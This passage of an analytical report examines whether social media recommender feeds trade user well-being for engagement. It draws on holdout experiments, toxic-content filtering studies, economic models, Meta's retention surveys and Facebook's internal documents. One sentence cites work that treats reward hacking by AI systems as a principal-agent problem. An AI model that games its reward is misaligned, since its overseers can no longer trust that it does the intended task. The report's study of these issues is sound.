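| YouTube demotes "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in a holdout group after three months |
| Facebook removes some quality terms from a random group's ranking | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
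| Facebook sends only a few, more relevant notifications | Fewer visits | More use and higher satisfaction after a year |

The third case is the reverse of the others, because Facebook made the feed worse and use rose before it fell. The terms against clickbait and links to pages full of ads mattered most. In all four cases, a launch test of one or two weeks would probably have led the company to the wrong decision, even if it cared only about use.

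The notification experiment suggests why the benefit can take so long. Many notifications interrupt people who would have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) describes how Instagram identified these users by randomly dropping half of the eligible notifications and training a model to predict how much difference a daily digest made to each person. Other people visit less when the notifications stop. On Facebook, use took months to recover, as people came to open the app more often without a prompt.

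These cases are good evidence that short tests mislead companies about their own interests, but weaker evidence that companies generally gain from serving users well. Both YouTube results come from the company itself, which has little reason to publicise improvements that never benefited it. Facebook's quality holdout is more persuasive because it became public through leaked documents and a journalist's book.

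A more basic problem is that three of the four tests measured only use, and the fourth measured use and satisfaction with the product. Clickbait is also an easy case for the optimists, because people who click on it soon realize it wasted their time. A feed that slowly makes someone sleep worse may not drive them away, since they may never connect their poor sleep to the feed.

People can use a feed ranked by predicted engagement much more than a chronological one, yet say they want its posts only slightly more. Several platforms have kept groups of users on mostly chronological feeds for months or years, and these groups used the product substantially less. People in Twitter's group, which dates from 2016, saw about 38% fewer posts a day. If return visits followed well-being closely, engagement ranking would have to be much better for people than chronological order. But in Milli and colleagues'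 audit, people wanted the tweets chosen by engagement ranking only 0.06 SD more than the chronological ones.

### What hiding toxic content cost

Insults may hold people's attention for much longer than clickbait does, so a company that removes them could permanently lose some usage. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2022) measured this loss without the platforms' help. The researchers recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension. The extension recorded what everyone saw for two weeks, then hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group for six weeks. It hid any text that a classifier predicted more than 30% of people would call toxic.

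| Outcome | Effect of hiding toxic text |
|---|---|
| Posts, comments and replies hidden | 7% of the total |
| Engagement index for the three platforms | −0.054 SD |
| Time on Facebook | −9.2%, or 1.3 minutes a day |
| Advertisements seen on Facebook | −27% |
| Advertisements seen on Twitter | −6% |
| Time on 38 related sites without the filter | +22%, or 1.8 minutes a day |
| Toxicity of what participants wrote on Facebook | −30% |
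| Toxicity of what participants wrote on Twitter | −25% |

The researchers estimated the lost advertising revenue at $440 over the whole study, or about 60 cents per participant. A platform could make up such a loss if advertisers paid more to appear in a more civil feed, but the researchers doubt advertisers would pay much more. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, many advertisers said they were worried about what their ads would appear beside. The price of a thousand impressions fell from $1.75 to $0.68 in 2023 but had risen to $2.23 by 2024.

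The company would also bear the whole cost of a cleaner feed but receive only part of the benefit. Participants' own posts were less toxic, which presumably made the site more pleasant for people outside the experiment. Participants also spent less time on the filtered sites and moved much of that time to other social media, such as Reddit. A platform that cleans up its feed when its rivals don't may therefore lose some users to them.

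A 27% fall in advertisements seen is surprisingly large when only 7% of text disappeared, and an experiment with 742 people can't measure such effects precisely. Six weeks is also a short time, and use might have recovered later. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down after three weeks but had more than recovered by three months.

To find out why toxic posts attract attention, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues showed different sets of posts to 4,120 people in an online survey. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing for it. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read further hateful posts than to read neutral ones, but swearing made no such difference. In the abstract of their January 2025 draft, the researchers concluded that engagement and welfare need not go together. In the abstract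 of the May 2026 revision, they claim only that toxic content arouses curiosity and so raises engagement.

Hiding toxic posts may not help people, even if it costs the company money. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar six-week experiment with 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit, which measured anxiety and depression with standard questionnaires. Hiding toxic content worsened symptoms by 0.15 SD and raised the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar share of posts at random had no such effect.

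Participants whose extension hid toxic content also felt lonelier. The harm was greater for people who saw more posts from ordinary users and fewer from large accounts. It was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussion is organised by subject. The researchers suggest that hostile posts are often part of people's social lives, so hiding them cuts people off from what those around them are arguing about.

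If this is right, people in the earlier experiment may have used Facebook less because the filtered version was worse for them, in which case the company's interests and theirs coincided. But the estimate is two and a half times the benefit that Allcott and colleagues found from leaving Facebook altogether, which seems too large an effect for hiding a small part of the feed. Its standard error is 0.05 SD, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25 SD, and like other statistically significant results from small experiments, the estimate is probably too high. The finding needs to be replicated before a platform relies on it. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that content is bad for readers just because outside raters call it toxic.

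### Advertising and subscription in one model

People often blame advertising for the difference between what companies want and what is good for users, and expect subscriptions to remove it. Ana, the invented user from Kleinberg and colleagues' model, can help show how far this is true. The extra assumptions and the numbers are also invented.

Ana's session contains five items she wants, each worth 3 to her after allowing for her time, and x items she doesn't want but watches anyway, each worth −1. The session is therefore worth 15 − x to her. A company with no rivals chooses x and can change it at no cost.

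Many people share Ana's tastes, but opening the app costs them different amounts, depending on what else they could be doing. These costs are spread evenly between 0 and 15. People know what a session is worth, and they open the app if that exceeds their cost plus any fee. A company that lives on advertising earns a fixed amount, a, for each item viewed, while a company that lives on subscriptions charges a fee, f, for each session. Their income per person is

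advertising income = a × (5 + x) × (15 − x)/15

subscription income = f × (15 − x − f)/15

In the first formula, 5 + x is the number of items in a session and (15 − x)/15 is the share of people who open the app. Raising x adds unwanted items, which makes sessions longer but drives some people away. Advertising income is highest when x is 5. The subscription company earns nothing from longer sessions, and each unwanted item lowers what people will pay, so it sets x at 0 and charges 7.5.

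| Feed | Unwanted items per session | Share of people who use it | Average gain per person, after any fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for by advertising | 5 | 67% | 3.3 |
| Paid for by subscription | 0 | 50% | 1.9 |
| Free, with nothing unwanted | 0 | 100% | 7.5 |

The long-run argument is partly right in this model. A company that looked only at session length would raise x towards 15, the point at which Ana gets nothing from her visit. An advertising company that also considers lost visits would stop at 5. But it has no reason to go below 5, because removing everything unwanted from the feed would cut its income per person by a quarter, from 6.67a to 5a.

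The subscription company makes the better feed, but people gain less from it on average because the fee keeps half of them out and takes half of the value from those who pay. So a company's source of income can improve what it recommends without making the public better off. A comparison of Netflix with YouTube should therefore include the people who can't or won't pay for Netflix.

A company with better content can also show more unwanted items, because people put up with more from a service they value highly. If Ana's five wanted items were worth 25 in total instead of 15, and the costs of opening the app ranged up to 25, the advertising company would show ten unwanted items instead of five. Even an excellent service can therefore be much worse than it could be.

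In the model, people stay away when a visit isn't worth it, but the evidence on self-control suggests that they often visit anyway. Suppose half of the people open the app out of habit, whatever is on it. Then fewer leave as the feed gets worse, and the most profitable number of unwanted items rises from 5 to 12.5. Subscribers who forget to cancel also give a company less reason to spend money on a better feed.

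### Why rivals may not help

In most markets, a company that made its product worse than necessary would lose customers to a rival. Cooper and Arnao, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, argue in an opinion article on ProMarket that large social networks face little such threat. Each new user makes a network more valuable to other users and to advertisers, and supplies data that help it choose engaging content. People may therefore stay even if they would prefer another app's design. The platforms compete mainly for advertisers, and their rivals also depend on advertising.

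In the model, a company can keep a user on a worse feed because her friends are there. The advertising company's feed is worth 10 to Ana. Suppose a new company offers a feed with nothing unwanted. It would be worth 15 to her with her friends on it, but if her friends account for 6 of the 15, it is worth only 9 until they move. Ana stays, and the advertising company doesn't have to change anything. If her friends accounted for only 4, the new feed would be worth 11, and the advertising company would have to drop at least one unwanted item to keep her.

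Cooper and Arnao discuss TikTok's success as an obvious objection to this argument. TikTok grew very quickly after 2020 by recommending popular videos from across the platform instead of posts from people's friends, and YouTube and Instagram copied it. Cooper and Arnao answer that all these companies still compete to maximise predicted engagement, so users can choose among many engaging services but few that are better for them.

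If a newcomer can take a large share of people's time within a few years, the market is less closed than Cooper and Arnao suggest, and the lack of healthier apps needs another explanation. Perhaps people often choose which app to open on impulse, just as they choose what to watch. Competition would then favour the app that is hardest to resist. Competition helps users only if they can tell which feed is better for them and act on that judgement.

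### Using an app because everyone else does

People may also return to an app that makes them worse off because staying away would be even worse. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) call a product a "product market trap" if its own users would prefer it not to exist. They tested for such traps among more than 1,000 American college students. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports the amounts and discusses what they might mean for policy.

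The students said how much money they would need to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to students who had asked for that amount or less. The students then answered the same question assuming that the other participants at their university would also be asked to leave. Finally, they said how much they would pay, or need to be paid, to have all the participants at their university leave, including themselves.

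| Choice, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users leave while others stay | Need $55 | Need $47 |
| Users leave while others are also asked to leave | Need $39 | Need $37 |
| Everyone leaves, valued by users | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Everyone leaves, valued by users and non-users | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

The average student who uses TikTok is $55 better off using it than going without it while others have it, but $24 worse off than if nobody on campus had it. This implies that going without TikTok while others use it is $79 worse than nobody having it. The corresponding figure for Instagram is $53. Among users who wished the platform didn't exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok said they used it for fear of missing out. Only 5% of students wished that a maps app, included for comparison, didn't exist.

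This may explain why people in the 2018 Facebook experiment wanted about $100 to leave for four weeks, even though leaving made them feel better. It also weakens the case for subscriptions, which led the company in the model to make a good feed because people would pay only for what benefited them. TikTok could charge the average student up to $55 for four weeks of access, even though that student would pay $24 to have the app removed from campus.

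A company in this position can gain by making life worse for people who stay away. Bursztyn and colleagues note that TikTok, for example, hides comments from people without accounts, and X doesn't show them full threads. They think feeds and notifications may also steer people towards whatever they would most mind missing, but they didn't test this. If they are right, such a feed would raise retention and lower well-being, and a holdout test that measured use wouldn't reveal the problem, however long it ran.

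Bursztyn and colleagues also doubt that splitting social media among more companies would solve the problem by itself. A student whose friends were spread across four apps might feel obliged to use all four.

The size of the effect is uncertain. With money at stake, 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on its existence, but when asked directly, only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the shares were 46% and 57%. Students' answers about a campus without TikTok may be less reliable than their answers about a month without it, because the campus is harder to imagine. Students probably also fear missing out more than older adults do. Some of the researchers have founded Nomo, a company that organises time away from social media, so they have an interest in the result. Even so, for both apps there is a large gap between how users value leaving alone and leaving together,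 which retention can't measure.

### Choosing surveys by whether people return

A company that cares only about retention can still have a reason to survey its users if their answers help predict who will come back. Bakhshi and colleagues tested this at Meta with the three survey questions described earlier, about worth, interest and returning for similar posts. They call answers to the last question "Retentive Relevance". The version published in May 2026 reports the same correlations between the questions as the preprint, but its confidence intervals now contain those correlations.

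The researchers built a model to predict whether each person would return the next day and watch more than a minimal amount of recommended video. The model used 28 days of past use, activity on the day of the survey, what the person did with the video, the video's subject, and facts such as the person's age. They then added the answer to one survey question at a time. The table gives each model's accuracy and its AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

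| Model | Accuracy, everyone | AUC, everyone | Accuracy, people with little history | AUC, people with little history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| With "likely to return" | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| With "worth your time" | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| With "matches your interests" | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. Among people with little history, answering "very likely" raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

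Knowing whether a video had been worth someone's time didn't help at all to predict whether they would be back the next day. Knowing whether they expected to return did help, which is less surprising, since someone who opens the app every night can honestly answer "very likely" whatever they thought of the video. But the model already had a month of each person's history, so these answers must have added something that past use didn't show.

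Meta then used the question in ranking. It trained a small model to predict whether a user would answer favourably about a video, boosted videos with a predicted chance above 76%, and demoted those below 38%. In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. Likes rose by 0.17% and skips fell by 0.19%. Complaints changed much more, with reported content falling by 1.4%, negative feedback by 1.5% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%. The paper describes these figures as percentage changes in one place and percentage points in another, but only percentage changes make sense for sessions.

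Sessions rose by about three in every 10,000, and the true figure could be close to zero. The feed became noticeably better as measured by complaints. This modestly supports the long-run argument, since Meta tried to bring people back and ended up showing them less of what they disliked. But Meta didn't report survey answers, so the test doesn't show whether people found their time better spent.

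If a company keeps only the survey questions that predict return, it will keep Retentive Relevance and drop "worth your time". Its survey then becomes another measure of retention, and the company loses one way to find out where retention and well-being diverge. Someone who has just learned to fix a bicycle brake may say the video was worth their time but that they are unlikely to return for more like it, because the brake now works. A daily series about a celebrity divorce could easily get the opposite answers. A feed trained on the question about returning would favour the divorce series over the repair video.

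A company that selects videos for return might still get most of the benefit of selecting for worth. Answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.63. If that held for individual videos and the answers followed a normal distribution, videos one standard deviation above average on return would average 0.63 standard deviations above average on worth, nearly two-thirds of the improvement from selecting for worth directly. For videos about celebrities, technology and fashion, where the correlation was 0.51, the company would get about half. These correlations describe people's average answers for each type of content, though, so the overlap could well be smaller for single videos.

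Failure to predict next-day return is also a poor reason for a company to reject a survey question. Platforms at the 2024 workshop said that whether a survey model correlated with long-term retention depended on the wording, the period and whether they counted views or sessions. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day predictions and a 14-day test can't establish longer-run value. Answers to "worth your time" might therefore not predict tomorrow's visit but still help predict whether someone will be using the app next year. To find out, Meta would have to give predicted "worth your time" answers more weight for one group of users and compare their use with a holdout group's a year later.

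## How can inability be told from unwillingness?

The Knight-Georgetown Institute blames poor feeds on the advertising income that companies earn from engagement. That income gives companies a motive to run a worse feed, but it doesn't show that they could have run a better one, because a company that didn't know how to serve its users would have the same motive.

### Dividing the shortfall

To separate the two explanations, we can compare three feeds, in an accounting of our own. One is the feed that a fully informed ranker would choose, knowing what every item would do for every user. Another is the best feed that anyone could identify today, among those the company could afford to run. The last is the feed the company actually runs. If each feed has a score for how well it serves its users, then

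shortfall = (fully informed − best identifiable) + (best identifiable − actual)

The first bracket is the capability limit, and the second is the incentive limit. If the video app's three feeds score 8, 5 and 4, the shortfall is four points, of which three are capability (8 − 5) and one is incentive (5 − 4). If the owners cared only about their users, the feed would improve by one point, and any further improvement would require new knowledge.

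Nobody can observe all these scores. A company could roughly estimate the 4 by asking users how they are, but any estimate of the 5 depends on which evidence one trusts, and the 8 is a guess. Comparing the scores is mainly useful for seeing what people disagree about. A company that blames sparse feedback claims that the middle score is close to the actual one, while its critics say the middle score is much higher.

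### Knowledge a company could have bought

The middle score also depends on what information the company has paid to collect. Suppose the company turned down a survey programme that would have raised that score from 5 to 7. Two of the three points attributed to capability would then be due to incentives, so incentives would account for three of the four points instead of one.

A refusal to pay for research is a failure of incentives only if a company that counted its users' gain would have paid. Suppose the programme costs $50 million a year, is worth $100 million to users, and would bring the company $20 million in revenue. A company that considers only its own income declines, while one that also counts its users' gain accepts. If the programme cost $150 million, both would decline, and the two points would belong to the capability limit.

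Vendrov and Nixon suggested that better recommenders may be a public good. With the same numbers, if five companies could each earn $20 million from the research, together they could easily cover its $50 million cost, but none of them would pay for it alone.

It also matters which limit one removes first:

| | Company won't give up use for well-being | Company puts users first |
|---|---|---|
| Today's knowledge | 4 | 5 |
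| With the survey programme | 4 | 7 |

Giving the research to an unwilling company achieves nothing, and a change of heart without the research gains one point. Doing both gains three. An unwilling company has no use for the research, so it doesn't buy it, and can then truthfully say that it doesn't know how to do better. (The bottom-left score could be above 4 in practice, because several companies' survey models raised use as well as satisfaction.)

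Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, makes a similar distinction for chemicals. Some uncertainty is "trans-scientific", meaning that no feasible experiment could remove it. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would have to expose three million animals and compare them with three million unexposed ones. Other uncertainty is "preventable", meaning that a reasonable investment in research would remove it. When Wagner wrote, more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research.

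No company can measure what a single clip does for well-being, but a very large platform can compare how whole feeds affect it. If the platform hasn't tried, it can't justify that by saying that single clips are impossible to measure.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

*Homo Ignorans*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, defines deliberate ignorance as "the conscious choice not to seek or use knowledge". A company can therefore be deliberately ignorant by never running a survey or by running one and disregarding the answers.

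Wagner explains why manufacturers might choose ignorance. Under the American rules she describes, people who say a product made them ill have to produce research showing that it did. The manufacturer is in the best position to do that research, but if it finds a danger, its findings can be used in lawsuits against it. If it does no research, it can usually avoid liability because nobody else is likely to do any either.

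Platforms now have a similar reason for caution. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a woman who had used social media compulsively since childhood. According to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), the jurors concluded that Meta and Google had deliberately built addictive apps and that their executives knew it. Meta replied that no one can link teenagers' mental health to a single app, and it has since appealed, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). One jury's verdict doesn't establish what feeds do to people in general. But a lawyer advising another platform on whether to commission a study of well-being would notice that the executives' knowledge counted against the companies.

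Courts can make ignorance less attractive. *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (2019) points out that people would have good reason to stay ignorant if ignorance always excused them. Judges can therefore treat someone who deliberately avoided the truth as if they had known it. In a 1973 asbestos case, a federal appeals court expected a manufacturer to foresee what an expert with a duty to test the product would have foreseen, according to NYU Law's *Products Liability* (2014), a course outline. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), Wagner goes further, arguing that liability rules should require companies to rigorously investigate the widespread harms they may be causing.

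A company's ignorance of how its recommender affects well-being is deliberate only if somebody chose it. The company may not have run a study because nobody thought of one, or because its statisticians expected an effect too small to detect. Showing that somebody chose ignorance would require something like a record of a proposal for a feasible study and of the reasons for rejecting it.

### How a well-meaning owner can get a bad feed

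Inability can explain part of the incentive limit, just as incentives can explain part of the capability limit. The gap between 5 and 4 in the accounting, which looks like unwillingness, can arise even if the owner sincerely wants to serve users, because use is much easier to measure than well-being.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) illustrates the problem with the example of a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics say teachers would work harder on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

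Suppose a ranking team has ten engineers. For a fixed salary, each will happily spend a week on whatever the owner asks. She values their work at the number of weeks spent on increasing use multiplied by the number spent on well-being, so it is worthless to her if they spend no time on well-being. She can measure use but not well-being.

| How she pays the team | Weeks on use | Weeks on well-being | Value to the owner |
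|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary, with a request to divide the time equally | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Salary plus a bonus for use | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus gets two extra weeks of work out of the team but makes all of it worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a similar result for a building contractor when the customer can measure punctuality but not care or courtesy. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, draws all the contractor's effort away from care, so a fixed wage is best.

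The result is this extreme because the contractor doesn't prefer either task and because a job done without care is worth nothing. If the engineers cared enough about users to keep three of their twelve weeks for well-being, the owner would get 9 × 3 = 27, and a small enough bonus would be worth paying.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for less extreme cases. When the owner can measure one task exactly and can't measure the other at all, it comes to

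best reward = value of measured work − (displacement × value of unmeasured work)

Displacement is how much unmeasured work is lost for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose another week of work on use is worth 10 to the owner and another week on well-being is worth 8. If each extra week on use displaces half a week on well-being, she should reward it at 6 instead of 10. If it displaces a whole week, she should reward it at 2.

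Poor measurement can therefore lead a team to behave as if nobody at the company cared about users. A manager whose promotion depends on the number of daily users will probably reject a change that makes people happier but reduces visits, even if the owner would have approved it. But the theory also predicts that an owner who valued well-being and knew she couldn't measure it would tie rewards less closely to use, so leaving such rewards in place is evidence of unwillingness.

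The owner would have other remedies too. Holmstrom and Milgrom find it best to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, with stronger rewards for the first. They also treat restrictions as a substitute for rewards, so the owner could forbid any launch that lowers survey ratings. But separate teams would be less effective for a feed than for a school, because both teams change the same ranking formula and can undo each other's work.

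The ranking model raises the same problem because engineers train it on what they can measure. Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, blames easily measured goals such as ad clicks for side effects that are hard to measure. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares such faulty goals with contracts that leave out part of what the parties want. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to AI systems. Giving less weight to predicted engagement has an effect similar to paying an employee a fixed wage.

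### Was there a feasible safer design?

Courts in product-liability cases often have to decide whether a manufacturer could have made its product safer. New Jersey Courts' *Design Defect* (1999), a model jury instruction revised in 2010, says the main issue in many or most cases is whether a reasonable safer design existed. Such a design would have reduced the danger without impairing the product's usefulness or making it too expensive to sell. The manufacturer has a defence if, when it sold the product, no practical and technically feasible alternative would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's function.

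For a feed, this question compares the middle score with the actual one. The comparison can also include knowledge the company could have bought, because a design may be feasible even if the manufacturer never looked for it.

The alternative has to be safer overall, not just for the person who was injured. Chronological order is therefore a doubtful alternative, because its effects on Facebook were mixed. Hiding toxic posts would fail this test if later studies confirm that it worsens anxiety and depression.

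The parties would probably disagree about what a feed is for. Nearly every calmer feed would be worse at holding people's attention, but it may be better at showing them things they are glad to have seen. In discussing a separate defence for dangers inherent in a product, the New Jersey instruction cites a ruling that distinguishes essential features from merely desirable ones. Autoplay is hard to call essential, since people can use a video app without it. Ranking by predicted interest is easier to call essential, because without it people would have to search through millions of clips.

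### Five tests

Outsiders can't observe the middle score directly, so they need indirect evidence. We suggest five questions to which the two explanations predict different answers.

| Question | If the company can't tell what serves users | If it can tell but prefers something else |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company know of a better feed? | Its experiments found none, or gave conflicting results | Its experiments found one that it didn't launch or later withdrew |
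| How much use did it give up for a better feed? | It accepted lasting losses when the benefit to users was clear | It made improvements only when they cost little or no use |
| How much did it spend on measuring well-being, compared with measuring advertising? | It spent heavily on both but learned little about well-being | It spent little on well-being, although further research looked promising |
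| Does its behaviour change when its incentives change? | The feed stays much the same until someone makes a discovery | The feed soon improves by methods the company already had |
| Do builders without the incentive succeed? | They have the same difficulties | They build better feeds with similar knowledge |

Records of a better feed that the company shelved are the most direct evidence of unwillingness, but they can mislead. If a company tests 1,000 changes that make no difference to users, about 25 will appear by chance to make users significantly happier at the usual 5% level. Anyone who searches leaked files for shelved improvements will find some of these false positives. Nonresponse bias may also have given the company good reason to distrust a survey result. A result that the company replicated and believed at the time is much better evidence. A company that never ran the experiments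 will have no record of a better feed, so the lack of such records doesn't show that it was willing to improve.

A drop in use counts as a sacrifice only if the company expected it to last. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos increased watch time within months, so a company that cared only about use could have made the same change. Companies may also accept less use to please advertisers or to avoid regulation. Conversely, a company may refuse to accept less use because it sincerely believes that people use its product less when it serves them worse.

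It therefore helps to look at many decisions together. Suppose a company tested changes that improved survey answers by 1%, 3% and 10%, and rejected every one that reduced use. That would suggest that it gave users' answers almost no weight of their own. If it accepted larger drops in use for larger improvements, one could estimate how much use it was willing to give up for a given improvement.

Spending on advertising research is a useful comparison because measuring an advertisement's effect is statistically similar to measuring an effect on well-being. Few people who see an advertisement buy the product, some buy it weeks later in a shop, and others would have bought it anyway. If a company worked hard on that problem and hardly at all on well-being, sparse feedback can't be the whole explanation. But a purchase is a clear outcome with a price, so a company may learn more about advertising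 than about well-being for the same money. Total budgets therefore matter less than what the next study would have cost and what the company could have learned from it.

A large company can't plausibly say that it couldn't afford to survey users about their well-being. Some studies would cost little in lost advertising. Detecting a difference of 0.01 SD between two feeds takes about 6.4 million survey invitations. If each replaced one advertisement at Twitter's 2024 price of $2.23 per thousand, the company would lose about $14,000. Staff and months of running a second feed would cost far more, and nonresponse bias could still hide an effect that small.

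How quickly a company responds when incentives change helps distinguish inability from unwillingness. If a new law or lawsuit makes a bad feed more expensive and the feed improves within weeks, the company probably already knew how to improve it. If the improvement takes two years of new research, the company lacked the knowledge but could have paid for that research earlier. If nothing improves, the company may be unable to improve the feed, or the incentive may have been too weak. An award of $6 million, for instance, is trivial for Meta and Google, but KIOS reports that the verdict could influence thousands of other cases, and a thousand such awards would total $6 billion.

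Companies can also respond to a new incentive without helping users. A company that fears juries might remove autoplay, which jurors can easily see, but leave its ranking formula unchanged. It might also stop studying well-being, for the reasons Wagner gives.

Public broadcasters and academic researchers also build recommender systems, but their incentives differ from a large company's. If their systems make people better off with less data and fewer engineers, a large company could presumably do the same. Their failures are weaker evidence, because they may lack the data, money or popular content that a large company has. Their successes can also mislead, since people who choose a public broadcaster's app may already want a calmer feed than most TikTok users do. A fairer comparison would randomly assign users of the same platform to the company's feed or an independent one, as the Prosocial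 Ranking Challenge did with its five algorithms. But this tests only what outsiders can do with the posts a browser extension can reach, while the company can choose from every post on its platform.

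## What have companies done when a better feed cost them use?

In several publicly documented cases, a company rejected a better feed because people used it less, and in some others a company accepted less use. Nearly all of these cases concern Facebook and Instagram, because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave journalists a large set of internal documents in 2021, and lawsuits have since revealed more of them.

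### "Meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the news feed would favour posts that got friends and family interacting. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook, but thought the change would be good for the business in the long run.

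*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, reported a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, people were writing fewer posts of their own, and staff feared that users would eventually leave. Staff never fully worked out what caused the decline, but they concluded that video and other professional content was probably part of it. An employee in a training video gave the optimists' argument: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

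Facebook measured its success with a points system:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

On Facebook's points scale, 34 substantial comments were worth more than 1,000 likes, and furious comments counted the same as kind ones. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

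In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Facebook cared more about daily users than time spent, so this was a smaller sacrifice than Zuckerberg's announcement suggested.

The evidence on whether users benefited from the ranking change is mixed. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful, and slightly more of them gave Facebook the highest satisfaction rating than in a holdout group, though the company's survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many felt that their feeds had got worse. Unless those repeated surveys had a comparison group, the holdout result is better evidence of the ranking change's effect.

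The dispute over anger began that autumn, when Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. A BuzzFeed list of things that white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them arguments about race, while its articles on self-care and animals did poorly. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Facebook's own data scientists blamed the heavy weight the ranking gave to reshares for "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

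Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. Facebook's staff had made a narrower claim, that the change made the platform angrier. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw ranking, said that any algorithm risks promoting harmful content to some people, and that Facebook had a team to reduce it.

The evidence for the narrower claim is suggestive but not conclusive. Publishers and parties had an interest in changing the ranking, and BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after the 2017 clashes over Catalan independence, but the clashes alone might explain that. A holdout test couldn't settle this, because both groups see posts from publishers who have already adapted to the new ranking. The most persuasive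 evidence is that Facebook's researchers, who had far better data than anyone outside, repeatedly concluded in private that the claim was true.

Part of the new formula raised a post's score if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. In tests, reducing this boost for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending it to other subjects. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", meaning a drop in Facebook's count of "meaningful social interactions".

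By 2020, Zuckerberg's staff had been warning for well over a year that this measure rewarded outrage. He had introduced it for the sake of users' well-being and might have thought that protecting it protected them, but he also knew that engagement could diverge from what people liked. In a 2018 note that Cunningham and colleagues quote, he wrote that people engage more with content close to breaking the rules "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

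Facebook seems to have cared more about continued use than about immediate revenue. In February 2018 a researcher almost entirely turned off ranking for 0.05% of users. These users engaged much less and hid 50% more posts, but Facebook made more money from them, according to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021). Facebook kept its ranked feed, which is consistent with a fear of losing users later. In this case, the feed that helped Facebook retain users also seemed to be the one they wanted.

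### Demoting posts that were "bad for the world"

In November 2020, Facebook's engineers and data scientists posted the results of a series of experiments to the company's internal network. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a New York Times article, reported the results from a copy of the summary. Facebook had asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and posts with large audiences were more likely to be called bad. The team trained a model to predict the chance that users would call a post bad for the world, and demoted posts for which that chance was high.

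In early tests, people saw fewer objectionable posts but opened Facebook less often. According to the summary, the results were good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions", which motivated the team to try something else. In a second experiment, the team demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version.

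The effect of a demotion depends on its strength. Suppose the video app subtracts v × P(bad for the world) from each score, and that P(bad for the world) is 0.50 for the political rant and 0.05 for the brake lesson. With no penalty and a survey weight of 1, the rant leads by 1.10 to 1.00. If v is 0.5, the lesson leads by 0.975 to 0.85. If v is 0.1, the rant still leads, by 1.05 to 0.995. A company can therefore apply a mild penalty to many posts without changing the top of many feeds.

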